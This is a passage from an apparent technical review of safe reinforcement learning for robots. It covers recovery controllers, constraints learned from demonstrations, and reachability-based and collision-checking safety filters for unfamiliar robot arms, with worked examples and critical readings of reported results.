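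Each source of early data can miss situations that come up later. A slow robot rarely gets into the states in which a fast one falls. A simulator may have the wrong friction. Accident records show the results of human drivers' actions, but the critic needs to predict the results of the robot's own. Srinivasan and colleagues used only simulation, both for the early data and for testing. Thananjeyan and colleagues came closest to supervised failure when they deliberately steered robots into obstacles. Their block task suggests that a small amount of data can be enough.

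An engineer can sometimes skip this stage by writing a limit by hand. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's 60-kg quadruped learned to walk without falling because someone had set a maximum tilt in advance.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, combined a hand-written limit with a learned recovery controller and counted the falls that each stage required. For the Go1, a four-legged robot, the engineer defines the distance from normal standing as

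$$D(s) = \sqrt{(z - 0.3)^2 + \text{roll}^2 + \text{pitch}^2},$$

where $z$ is the height of the body in metres and the two tilt angles are in radians. When $D$ exceeds a set radius, the recovery controller takes over and brings the robot back towards standing. With a radius of 0.15 and the body at its normal height, this happens at a tilt of about 9°. The radius starts small and grows during training, so the policy gradually gets more freedom.

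The controller stays fixed while the main policy learns. SafeExplorer's PPO updates use only the steps on which the policy itself acted, because PPO goes wrong if it treats the controller's actions as the policy's own. Recovery RL's relabelling causes this error with PPO, though it suited the algorithm that Thananjeyan and colleagues used. SafeExplorer also trains the policy to imitate the controller, but only from successful recoveries.

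Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten repetitions each. These are the average numbers of falls:

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| SafeExplorer, main training | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Training the recovery controller | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction, main training only | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
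| Reduction, both stages | 21.3 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |

On the Ant and the Go1, most of the falls had moved to the earlier stage. This fits Srinivasan and colleagues' answer if that stage takes place in a simulator, where falls do no damage. It helps much less if the controller has to learn on a real robot.

The early falls also matter less if several tasks share one controller. If the Ant learned ten tasks, each with the same number of falls as this one, the reduction would rise from a factor of 2 to about 14. Daneshmand and colleagues note that reuse improves the figures, but they tested each controller on a single task.

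Constrained policy optimization needs no recovery controller. On the Ant it had 838 falls, about as many as SafeExplorer had in its main training alone, but its final reward was less than half of SafeExplorer's. On the Go1 it had 37,364 falls, more than PPO with no safety measure, and it ended near 0.96 falls per episode against a limit of 0.05. A ready-made recovery controller therefore seems most valuable on robots for which a constraint is hard to satisfy.

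Using a bad controller can be less safe than using none. The Ant's controller failed in 8.7% of its interventions, and SafeExplorer handled these failures by ignoring them when it imitated the controller. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, poor controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO had without a controller. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a controller's success rate before training begins.

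The hand-written part followed the same pattern as Kim and colleagues' constraints on legged robots. Height and tilt defined safety on all three robots, but each robot needed its own formula and radius. Each robot also needed its own recovery controller, so the learned part did not transfer between robots either.

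## Constraints learned from demonstrations

The safety critics in SQRL and Recovery RL learned from failures that a person had defined. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning doesn't need a person to define them. The program gets the task's reward function and recordings of experts doing the task safely, and it looks for behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the experts avoided. If a cook always carries plates around one patch of the floor when walking across it would be shorter, the robot can infer that it should avoid that patch too, even if nobody has told it that the floor is wet.

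Some rules are easier to show than to write. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of merging onto a highway, where the right gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. They also explain that methods for learning constraints from demonstrations usually assume a known reward, because otherwise many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same recordings. For example, a cook who does a task the longer way might be following a rule or might just prefer it.

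### From a detour to a constraint

The usual procedure starts with a constraint that forbids nothing and trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can. It then compares the policy's behaviour with the experts' and forbids what only the policy does. It trains the policy again under the new constraint, repeating these steps until the policy behaves like the experts.

Suppose a robot moves on a grid with columns a to c and rows 1 to 4, one square at a time and never diagonally. It has to get from a1 to c1 and loses a point per step. An expert demonstrating the task goes up to row 3, across to column c, and back down.

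| Round | Forbidden so far | Best path | Newly forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | a1, b1, c1 | b1 |
| 2 | b1 | a1, a2, b2, c2, c1 | b2 |
| 3 | b1, b2 | a1, a2, a3, b3, c3, c2, c1, as the expert did | nothing |

The expert had no reason to enter row 4, so each of the row's three squares could be safe or forbidden. That leaves eight constraints that explain the demonstration equally well. The smallest allows all of row 4, so the robot would drive into a hole at b4 on some later task. The largest forbids the whole row, so the robot could never fetch anything from there.

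A demonstration of a second task, from a4 to c4, shows whether b4 is safe. If the expert drives straight along row 4, all three squares are safe, but a detour through row 3 means b4 is forbidden.

In round 1 the robot drives through b1, which would be an accident on a real floor. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by fitting a model of the physics to the demonstrations. The program uses the model to find nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward and, without carrying it out, treats it as evidence of what is forbidden. In simulation this gave safer policies than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings, even though those methods also had data from policies that might break the constraint.

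### Many tasks under one constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, built a method around the second demonstration. (This is a different Kim from the one who led the work on legged robots.) They assume that the tasks have different rewards but share one constraint, just as a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Leaving out a term that steadies the updates, the program chooses the constraint $c$ that solves

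$$\max_{c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^{E}, c)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi_k$ stands for the policies trained so far on task $k$, and $\pi_k^E$ is the expert's policy on that task. The program considers only constraints that every expert satisfies. A square that an expert crosses on any task is therefore hard to forbid.

With a single task, this procedure tends to forbid too much. Many training algorithms reward varied behavior, so the policy occasionally visits every square. The program can then raise the sum by forbidding every square the expert didn't visit. On the small grid, it would forbid all of row 4.

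Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the learned constraint is safe on new tasks. Under the geometric condition, the program recovers the constraint completely. A policy on the grid can be described by 48 numbers, which record how often it takes each of 4 actions in each of 12 squares. Its cost is a weighted sum of these numbers. To recover the 48 weights, the program needs 48 optimal experts. None of them may behave like a mixture of the others, and the constraint must have kept each one from earning a higher reward. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions quite strong.

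The statistical condition asks for less. If the training tasks and the new tasks come at random from the same source, the learned constraint works well on average once the number of tasks reaches the order of

$$K \ge \log\!\Big(\frac{|\mathcal{F}_c|}{\delta}\Big)\,\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{F}_c|$ is the number of candidate constraints, $T$ is the length of a run, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For runs of 1,000 steps, the fraction alone is 4 million even with $\epsilon = 1$. The theorem shows that a constraint can be learned from enough tasks, but it does not explain success with only a handful. It guarantees safety only on average, so a rare task can still be dangerous, and it assumes that the physics stays the same.

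Kim and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged "ant" a speed limit or a boundary it must not cross. When they told the program which measurement mattered and that the constraint was linear, it recovered both limits almost exactly from 20 demonstrations each.

They then put the ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. With demonstrations of one task, the program inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the ten also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze.

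The experts had demonstrated all ten tasks, so this experiment did not test transfer to a new task. The learned constraint also records where the walls are in one particular maze. If the walls were moved, it would forbid the wrong places, while the written rule "do not walk through walls" would still be correct.

### Unknown rewards and shared penalties

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption of a known reward. They used the fact that when a constraint limits an average, a mixture of safe policies is also safe. If one demonstrator brushes a wall twice per run and another four times, and both are within the unknown limit, then any policy that averages between two and four is too. The limit might be five, but nobody could tell this from the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues proved that the set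 of all such mixtures is the largest that anyone can guarantee is safe without further assumptions.

Kim and colleagues object that a robot confined to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues report that their constraints transferred safely to new tasks and environments in grid worlds and a driving simulator.

They also proved that a single learned penalty cannot always replace a shared constraint. Suppose a rule allows a risky shortcut on at most half of all runs. The shortcut gains 1 point on one task and 2 points on another, and the expert uses it on exactly half the runs of both. A penalty makes that behaviour optimal only if it cancels the gain exactly, so it must be 1 on the first task and 2 on the second. The required penalty therefore depends on the task, even when a program learns it from perfect demonstrations. Kim and colleagues avoid the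 problem by giving the constraint a separate multiplier for each task.

### What a constraint inherits from the demonstrator's body

Suppose a car is heading for a tree at 10 metres per second and cannot steer away. It needs 10 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and 20 metres if it can brake half as hard. A safe driver with the weaker brakes will never be within 20 metres of the tree at that speed. In recordings of this driver, being 15 metres away at that speed therefore looks as forbidden as hitting the tree.

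*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens in general. Even with a perfect learner and ideal data, the learned constraint covers every state from which the demonstrator could not have avoided failure, not only the failures. It therefore depends on the demonstrator's brakes, steering and motors.

They confirmed this with two simulated cars, one agile and one clumsy, that had to drive around a circular obstacle. They learned a separate constraint from about 200 demonstrations by each car. The clumsy car's constraint covered a larger area, although the obstacle was the same.

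If a car with strong brakes learns to drive under the weak-braked car's constraint, it will be too cautious. A constraint transferred from the strong-braked car to the weak-braked one is too small, but this does no harm if the weak-braked car trains under it, because training teaches the car to brake earlier. Qadri and colleagues claim that moving a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a clumsy one also causes excess caution, but this does not follow from their definitions. Any state in which the agile robot is doomed also dooms the clumsy one, so the clumsy robot loses nothing by avoiding it. Qadri and colleagues derived these results mathematically and did not train a policy under another car's constraint.

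One proposed remedy is to collect demonstrations on several different machines and forbid only what all the learned constraints forbid. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent work showing that a similar approach can resolve the ambiguity in learned rewards, using demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of physics. A hand-written rule such as "do not touch the tree" needs no such remedy, because it does not depend on how well a particular machine brakes.

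### Moving learned rules between robots and tasks

Liu and colleagues say that learned constraints can generalise across environments. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) measured how well such constraints generalise, using the Point and Car robots on Safety Gym's goal and box-pushing tasks.

Their program records the robot's speed, its acceleration and 16 distance readings at every step of the demonstrations. A decision tree then divides the range of these measurements into boxes that enclose what the experts did, and the program forbids everything outside the boxes, which produces a list of readable rules. During training, the program counts how often the new policy breaks each rule, and afterwards it deletes the rules that the policy hardly ever broke. Those rules probably describe places with little reward,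 which the experts had no reason to visit.

In Baert and colleagues' introductory example, two boxes form an L, which is not convex. This contradicts their argument that the boxes together form a convex set, which would link their method to Lindner and colleagues' guarantee. The evidence for safety therefore has to come from the tests.

They learned a set of rules in each of the four settings, then trained a new policy under every set in every setting. The table gives the average reward over ten repetitions, with the true cost of entering hazards in brackets.

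| Rules learned from | Point, goal | Car, goal | Point, push | Car, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 13.9 (27.9) | 4.9 (35.1) | 0.6 (54.5) | 0.7 (47.4) |
| Car, goal | 12.2 (41.0) | 15.1 (33.7) | 0.9 (50.3) | 0.7 (48.7) |
| Point, push | 0.5 (4.5) | 0.1 (6.5) | 0.6 (26.2) | 0.4 (18.7) |
| Car, push | 0.1 (13.9) | 0.3 (14.4) | 0.5 (25.7) | 0.5 (24.6) |

Changing the task hurt performance more than changing the robot. Rules from the goal task were too lenient for pushing and roughly doubled the cost. Rules from the pushing task were so strict that robots on the goal task earned almost no reward. Changing the robot also hurt performance on the goal task, where the Car's rules raised the Point's cost by almost half and the Point's rules cut the Car's reward by two thirds. The good results for moving rules between robots on the pushing task are weak evidence of transfer because even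 the experts pushed the box badly.

The true rule was the same in all four settings, so the written cost would have transferred unchanged. The learned rules differed because they also included habits from the demonstrations. The rules learned from the Point's goal task, for example, include limits on speed and acceleration that are not in the true rule. The cost term that He and colleagues found by search transferred far better between the same robots and tasks, but it was added to a written cost that already marked the hazards.

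### Results without any transfer

Constraint learning can also fail in the same setting as the demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) compares several methods on four tasks from Safety Gym's successor. For each task, a person steered the robot by keyboard through 40 runs with no violations.

They tested a 2021 method called ICRL, which learns one constraint, and VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over constraints. Their own method, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate how closely a state resembles the demonstrated ones and lowers the value of unfamiliar states, without inferring a constraint. The table gives the cost, with the reward in brackets. Each figure for a trained policy is the mean of three training runs with different random seeds and 40 test episodes per run.

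| Method | Goal | Circle | Buttons | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure (SAC) | 49 (27.5) | 392 (58.8) | 299 (19.5) | 245 (1.5) |
| ICRL, its own best settings | 63 (23.2) | 178 (28.4) | 222 (0.3) | 203 (0.0) |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | 43 (−0.5) | 34 (8.2) | 146 (−15.8) | 179 (1.2) |
| VICRL | 63 (21.9) | 5 (26.3) | 35 (−14.1) | 56 (−9.1) |
| SafeQIL | 34 (5.3) | 29 (27.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 57 (−0.6) |
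| Person | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |

On the goal task, VICRL and one version of ICRL had a higher average cost than SAC, an ordinary learner with no safety measure. The other version of ICRL averaged slightly less than SAC, but its standard deviation across the three runs was 35, so the average is unreliable. The comparison with SAC also makes constraint learning look worse than it was, because ICRL and VICRL train their policies with PPO, which had costs of 61 and 57 on this task without any constraint. The inferred constraints therefore seem to have made little difference.

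On the circle task, VICRL cut the cost by more than 98% relative to SAC and earned slightly more reward than the person. The only danger in that task is a boundary, whereas the goal task has many scattered hazards. This may explain the difference in results, since *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced VICRL, mainly tested it on linear constraints. On the buttons and push tasks, VICRL had low costs but large negative rewards, so the robot was not doing the tasks.

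SafeQIL had the lowest cost on the goal task, but the person who gave the demonstrations earned twice as much reward with no violations. Papadopoulos and Vouros also tried two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, but this did not close the gap, and most methods generally got worse. They suspect that the person's style had drifted between recording sessions, so the demonstrations contained conflicting examples of how to handle similar situations.

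### Rules from German highways

Baert and colleagues also learned rules from real drivers, using drone recordings of German highways. The program inferred a safe following distance of about 19 metres from the recordings, so nobody had to work one out. Policies trained under the learned rules crashed and left the road less often than policies trained with hand-written penalties for those two events. This is good evidence for learning constraints, at least on the roads that supplied the data.

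It also inferred that a car must never drive slower than 20.67 metres per second, or about 74 km/h, evidently because the drivers in the recordings had little reason to go slower. In a traffic jam, this rule would forbid the car from braking to a stop, which would be the only safe thing to do. Another rule, which Baert and colleagues themselves call debatable, pushes the car towards a lane further left in certain traffic.

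A person still has to choose the measurements that the rules can use. *ILCL* (2025), which tests learned constraints in newly generated environments, gives every method features related to the true constraint. Baert and colleagues chose speed, the gaps to other cars and the distance to the edges of the road. They did not include weather, so their rules cannot require a longer gap in the rain, even if the recorded drivers kept one.

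## A safety filter tested on robot arms it was not trained on

SQRL's safety critic works for only one robot body. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) built a critic that works for many by describing any arm as a list of its links. They then tested it on robots left out of its training, which Srinivasan and colleagues had not done with SQRL. The CrossSafe critic is part of a safety filter, which checks every action another controller proposes and replaces the ones it rates as unsafe.

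### How close the robot will come

Where SQRL's critic predicts a probability of failure, CrossSafe's predicts a distance, using a method from control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. An engineer first writes a function $h(s)$ that is negative in every state that counts as a failure. In CrossSafe, $h$ is the distance between the robot and an obstacle, and it is negative when they overlap. The value of a state is the smallest $h$ that the robot will meet from then on if it does everything it can to stay safe:

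$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t).$$

If $V$ is negative, no policy can prevent the failure. The lowest point lies either in the present or in the future, which gives the Bellman equation

$$V(s) = \min\big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to.

Suppose a gripper slides towards a wall and can lower its speed by 1 cm per step at every step. It is 2 cm from the wall and moving at 3 cm per step. This is what happens if it brakes as hard as it can:

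| Step | Speed | Distance $h$ | Value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| now | 3 | 2 | min{2, −1} = −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | min{0, −1} = −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The gripper has not touched anything yet, but its value is already −1 because it cannot stop in time. From 4 cm away it would stop with 1 cm to spare. A gripper that could slow by only half a centimetre per step would need 7.5 cm to stop, so its value from 4 cm away would be −3.5. What counts as safe depends on how quickly the machine can slow down, as it did for the constraints that Qadri and colleagues studied.

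Exact methods calculate $V$ on a grid of states. The gripper's state has two numbers, so with 100 values for each the grid has 10,000 points. A robot with two six-jointed arms has 12 joint angles and 12 joint speeds, and the same grid would have $10^{48}$ points. Researchers therefore train a network to approximate $V$. As *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, the Bellman equation above is unsuitable as a training target, because repeated updates need not settle on one answer. Fisac and colleagues solved this in 2019 by adding a discount $\gamma$, and CrossSafe's critic $Q$ trains towards their target:

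$$y = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\min\big\{h(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big\}.$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the chance that the run continues for another step. Tabbara and colleagues set it to 0.9 and use 25 steps a second, so the critic's average horizon is 10 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. A gripper 9 cm from the wall and moving at 5 cm per step needs 10 cm to stop, so its true value is −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted value is about +0.86, so a filter would let it continue. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is −0.80, which has the right sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues more generally that some discounted versions change what the value means.

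CrossSafe also assumes that each action has only one possible result. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* sets out the stricter theory, in which the robot always faces the most harmful disturbance possible.

### One hand movement, two different arms

Many robot policies choose only how the hand should move, because an instruction such as "2 cm to the left" means the same thing on every arm. But each arm bends differently to carry it out, so one robot's elbow may hit a box that another's clears. *EmbodiSteer* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on demonstrations by a gripper with no arm attached, then ran it on nine simulated arms among obstacles. When the task was to turn on a tap, the Panda arm collided in 94% of runs and the iiwa7 in 28%, with the same policy, gripper and obstacle layout.

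CrossSafe's filter therefore needs to know the whole arm. It starts from HoloBrain-0, an existing network that turns camera images and joint readings into two sets of tokens, which are lists of 256 numbers. Each scene token describes a patch of the surroundings, and each robot token describes one link. Tabbara and colleagues kept this network frozen and added 16 numbers to each robot token:

- the link's position, as a fraction of the arm's reach
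- its orientation
- how fast it is moving and turning
- how far along the arm it is
- which of the two arms it belongs to
- how far the gripper is open.

The filter used link speeds because the same joint speeds move the links of different arms differently. Dividing by each arm's reach makes similar poses look alike on long and short arms.

Each link's token then gathers information from the scene tokens, with a weight that depends on how far away each patch is and in which direction. One network, shared by all links and all robots, gives every link a safety score $Q_i$, and a soft minimum combines the scores:

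$$Q = -T \log \sum_i e^{-Q_i/T}, \qquad T = 0.4.$$

The filter can therefore handle any number of joints. A pair of six-jointed arms has 14 tokens, including one per gripper, and a pair of seven-jointed arms has 16. If all links have similar scores, the two extra links lower the formula's total by about 0.05, which makes the filter slightly more cautious with the seven-jointed pair.

At every step, the filter applies the rule

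$$a = \begin{cases} a_{nominal} & \text{if } Q(s, a_{nominal}) \ge 0, \\ \pi_{safe}(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{safe}$ is a second learned policy that moves the joints so as to keep $Q$ as high as possible. It respects the joint speed limits in each robot's description file, the same source that Kim and colleagues used for legged robots. One pass through the networks takes 73 milliseconds on the graphics card that Tabbara and colleagues used, and a control step lasts 40. A simulator can wait for the answer, but a real robot would need faster hardware or fewer checks.

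### Five robots, each left out in turn

Tabbara and colleagues used five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting bread in a basket. In each test scene, they put a drinks box about the size of a small toaster on the path between the object and its destination. The nominal controller was a motion planner that had no information about the box. They trained five filters, each on four of the robots, and tested each filter on all five robots, with 50 runs for every combination of robot and task.

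The table shows the share of runs with a collision and, in brackets, the share in which the robot completed its task. Both are averaged over the tasks.

| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and others | Filter trained only on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6% (26.8%) | 29.3% (22.6%) | 56.0% (29.2%) |
| Franka | 66.0% (40.4%) | 57.1% (28.0%) | 60.4% (45.2%) |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% (32.8%) | 42.5% (27.9%) | 40.0% (30.0%) |
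| UR5 | 61.2% (37.2%) | 56.9% (37.6%) | 48.4% (38.8%) |
| Aloha | 66.4% (24.0%) | 13.3% (2.2%) | 44.4% (4.0%) |
| Average | 64.1% (32.2%) | 39.8% (23.7%) | 49.8% (29.4%) |

On average, a filter lowered the collision rate by 14 percentage points on a robot it had never controlled, compared with 24 points on robots from its training. The learned filter transferred but lost about two fifths of its benefit, and the new robot still hit the box in half of all runs.

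Collision rates differed widely between robots. Across the five filters, the standard deviation of the collision rate was 3.8 points on trained robots and 8.3 on held-out ones. Each held-out figure comes from a single trained filter, so nobody knows how much it would change if the training were repeated. The ARX-X5 and the UR5 had fewer collisions when using a filter that was not trained on them than when using filters that were, which suggests that chance has a considerable effect on the results.

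The Franka is the hardest case because it has seven joints per arm and the other four robots have six, so the filter had to move a joint that no robot in its training had. On the Franka, collisions fell from 165 to 151 in 250 runs, and more runs succeeded. More than half of that improvement came from one task, placing a container on a plate. On the Piper, collisions rose from 129 to 140 and fell on only one of the five tasks. Both changes are small, and counting the Franka as a success would mean counting the Piper as a failure.

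Aloha's collision rate was low, but its task completion fell from 24% without a filter to 4% or less with one. The filter seems to have kept the arms away from the box by preventing them from doing the task, as happened with the overcautious agents in SafeLife. On all the robots, tasks probably fail partly because the planner isn't given the box's position. After the filter has pulled the arm back, the planner makes a new plan that may lead straight to the box again.

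A run can count as both a success and a collision, because a robot can hit the box and still finish the task. Without a filter, the ARX-X5 hit the box in 82% of its block-stacking runs and succeeded in 72%, so at least 54% of the runs involved both.

Tabbara and colleagues also measured contact force, counting runs without a collision as zero. The average fell from 180 newtons without a filter to 114 on trained robots and 103 on held-out ones. Dividing these averages by the collision rates gives the average force in runs with a collision, which was about 280 newtons without a filter, 285 on trained robots and 207 on held-out ones. The filter therefore made collisions less frequent on the robots it was trained on, but did not reduce their force.

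### Whether variety helps

If safety knowledge is common to different bodies, a filter should transfer better after training on several of them. Tabbara and colleagues trained five more filters, each on a single robot, and tested each one on the other four robots. The robots collided in 54.4% of runs with these filters, compared with 49.8% with the filters trained on four robots. They had predicted a difference in this direction, and it agrees with what Dasari and colleagues found when they trained models on varied robot data.

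However, the 4.6-point gap is small compared with the standard deviation of about 8 in both groups, and it does not hold for every robot. On the Piper and Aloha, the filters trained on a single other robot had fewer collisions on average (45.8% and 34.8%) than the filter trained on four. The filters trained on four robots also started with four times as many recorded runs, so the extra data may explain some of the gain.

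The evidence for the filter's design is mixed too. Tabbara and colleagues removed the 16 added numbers and the weighting by distance and direction, separately and together. On held-out robots, the version with neither had 51.5% collisions and completed 35.0% of tasks, which was slightly more collisions but also more completed tasks than the full filter. On the robots used in training, it had fewer collisions and completed more tasks. The strongest evidence for the additions comes from the Franka, on which all three reduced versions collided at least as often as the robot with no filter, and two of them at least 10 percentage points more often.

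Three features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about learned safety. A person wrote $h$, so the filter learned to predict a hazard that had already been defined. Calculating $h$ during training required the exact positions of the robot and the box. The hazard was also the same motionless box in training and testing.

"Held out" also means only that the filter was not trained on a robot. The encoder, HoloBrain-0, may have been trained on all five, as Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge. They used the version trained further on RoboTwin, the same family of simulated tasks as their own tests, and the *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists 200,000 training steps for that stage. A robot that was also new to the encoder would be a harder test.

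Finally, the filter does not guarantee safety, because the theory's guarantee is for the exact $V$, which the critic only approximates. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that learning a good estimate takes many samples, which makes safety hard to guarantee when a robot has few attempts. Tabbara and colleagues plan to calibrate the critic statistically and to try it on real robots.

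### Recalculating the safe region for each arm

A program can also protect an unfamiliar arm without learning anything about safety. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026; first titled *Any-Body Guard*) uses a collision checker of the kind that comes with robot simulators. The checker uses the robot's description file and the positions and shapes of nearby objects to compute whether a set of joint angles would make the arm hit itself or one of those objects.

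Before each movement, the program works out which joint angles near the present ones are safe:

1. It takes the box of all joint angles that the arm could reach in one step.
2. It draws 1,024 random points from the box and runs the checker on each.
3. If too many collide, it searches between a colliding point and the present position for the last free point, and cuts off everything beyond it with a flat plane.
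4. It repeats the sampling in the smaller region, up to 12 times, until a statistical test passes.

The program then shortens the proposed movement without changing its direction. Suppose a joint may turn by up to 0.015 radians per step but the safe region ends at 0.006. The program multiplies every movement in that direction by 0.4, so 0.010 becomes 0.004 and even a safe 0.005 becomes 0.002. The arm therefore slows down as it nears an obstacle. If the test never passes, the arm moves towards the middle of the safe region.

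The guarantee concerns the region. With a confidence of 99.5%, no more than 2% of its volume should contain collisions. The sampling theorem behind this requires

$$M \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,\tau^2}$$

samples, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted share, $\delta$ is the chance of error and $\tau$ is a setting of the test. With the values that Beaudin and colleagues chose (0.02, 0.005 and 0.5), this is about 2,100 samples, twice as many as they drew. By the same formula, 1,024 samples give a confidence of about 92%. Turning a share of volume into a chance of collision also requires the assumption that the arm is equally likely to go anywhere in the region, which Beaudin and colleagues consider reasonable but want to test further.

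The results were much better than the guarantee requires. A simulated Franka arm had to pick a can out of a bin of other objects. It was in collision for 31.3% of time steps without protection and 0.04% with X-Safe (the accompanying text gives 0.02%). RAIL, an earlier method with its own guarantee, reduced collisions to 0.8% of time steps but lowered the success rate from 73% to 53%, compared with 66% for X-Safe. When Beaudin and colleagues made the arm stop instead of moving to the middle of the region, success fell to 44% because the arm got stuck next to obstacles.

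A real xArm7 with an obstacle in its way collided in all 25 runs without X-Safe and in none of the 25 runs with it. With so few runs, the true collision rate with X-Safe could still be as high as about 11%. The arm also took almost twice as long with X-Safe, and some runs failed because the policy kept pushing towards the obstacle while X-Safe kept pushing back.

### Steering the arm while the policy plans

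EmbodiSteer, the other method without safety training, works inside the policy. Its policy is a diffusion model, which begins with a random hand movement and refines it in 16 rounds. After each round, the program converts the movement into joint angles for the particular arm and looks for the smallest correction $\Delta q$ that moves the arm away from obstacles:

$$\min_{\Delta q}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta q^\top H\,\Delta q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h^\top \Delta q \ \ge\ \kappa\,\big(d_{safe} - h\big).$$

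As in CrossSafe, $h$ is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The matrix $H$ penalizes moving the hand off its path more than moving the rest of the arm, so an arm with a spare joint can swing its elbow aside while its hand keeps following the path. The constraint requires more movement the further the arm is inside the margin $d_{safe}$, and its strength $\kappa$ grows over the 16 rounds. Wang and colleagues manually set the margin at 5, 7 or 10 cm, depending on how the obstacles were arranged.

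The corrections did not guarantee safety, because the program assumes distances change linearly and limits the size of each correction. The benefit also varied between arms: on the tap task, steering reduced the Panda arm's collision rate from 94% to 42%, but the Rizon4 arm's rate was still 88% with steering.

| | CrossSafe | X-Safe | EmbodiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | two days per filter | none | none |
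| What it must know about obstacles | depth-camera images | position and shape | position and shape, as boxes |
| Guarantee | none | probabilistic, for obstacles that stay still | none |
| Arms | 5 simulated pairs | 1 simulated, 1 real | 9 simulated, 2 real |
| Collisions in simulation | 64.1% to 49.8% of runs (held-out robots) | 31.3% to 0.04% of time steps | 56.8% to 11.7% of runs |
| Collisions on real arms | not tested | 25 to 0 of 25 runs | 58 to 4 of 60 runs |
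| Task success in simulation | 32.2% to 29.4% | 73.3% to 66.4% | 36.0% to 63.3% |

The three methods were tested on different tasks, and nobody has compared them on the same one, so the table cannot rank them precisely. Still, the two methods that calculate safety from a model of the arm collided far less often on new arms than the one that learned it, and the difference is too large to ignore. Their central rule, that the arm must not overlap an obstacle, is hand-written and needed no change from one arm to another. This counts against the claim that hand-written safety cannot transfer to new robots, at least for collisions, where the description file supplies everything that differs between robots.

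Unlike the other two methods, CrossSafe needs no list of obstacles while it runs. This is an advantage because errors in the list cause accidents. When Wang and colleagues shifted and resized the boxes in the program's map by about 10 mm and turned them slightly, collisions on a coffee-making task rose from 2.8% to 6.8% and success fell from 57% to 45%. On the real xArm7, Beaudin and colleagues located the obstacle with a camera, added a 2 mm margin for error and had no collisions in 20 runs. Neither of the methods that rely on a list would prevent a collision with an object that the perception system missed.

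Beaudin and colleagues also say that handling people who move, or enforcing a rule such as not spilling liquid, will require new checks that run fast enough. With a learned filter, the robot could operate without running these checks, but Tabbara and colleagues would still have to write them for training, because their critic learns from $h$.

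## Household robots and safety rules written by language models

The filters for unfamiliar robot arms all enforced one rule, that the arm must not overlap an obstacle. A robot that cooks and cleans in a home needs many more rules, and some of them depend on more than where things are. Handing a guest a plate of peanut biscuits takes the same movement whether or not the guest has an allergy, so a rule about joint angles and distances gives the same result in both cases.

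### Hazards that depend on meaning

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call this kind of safety semantic. Their examples of violations include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. They contrast it with physical safety, which means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions, falls and excessive forces. Because these hazards can be described as physical states, engineers can prevent them with mathematical methods such as reachability and constrained reinforcement learning, which already work on cars, drones, four-legged robots and space robots.

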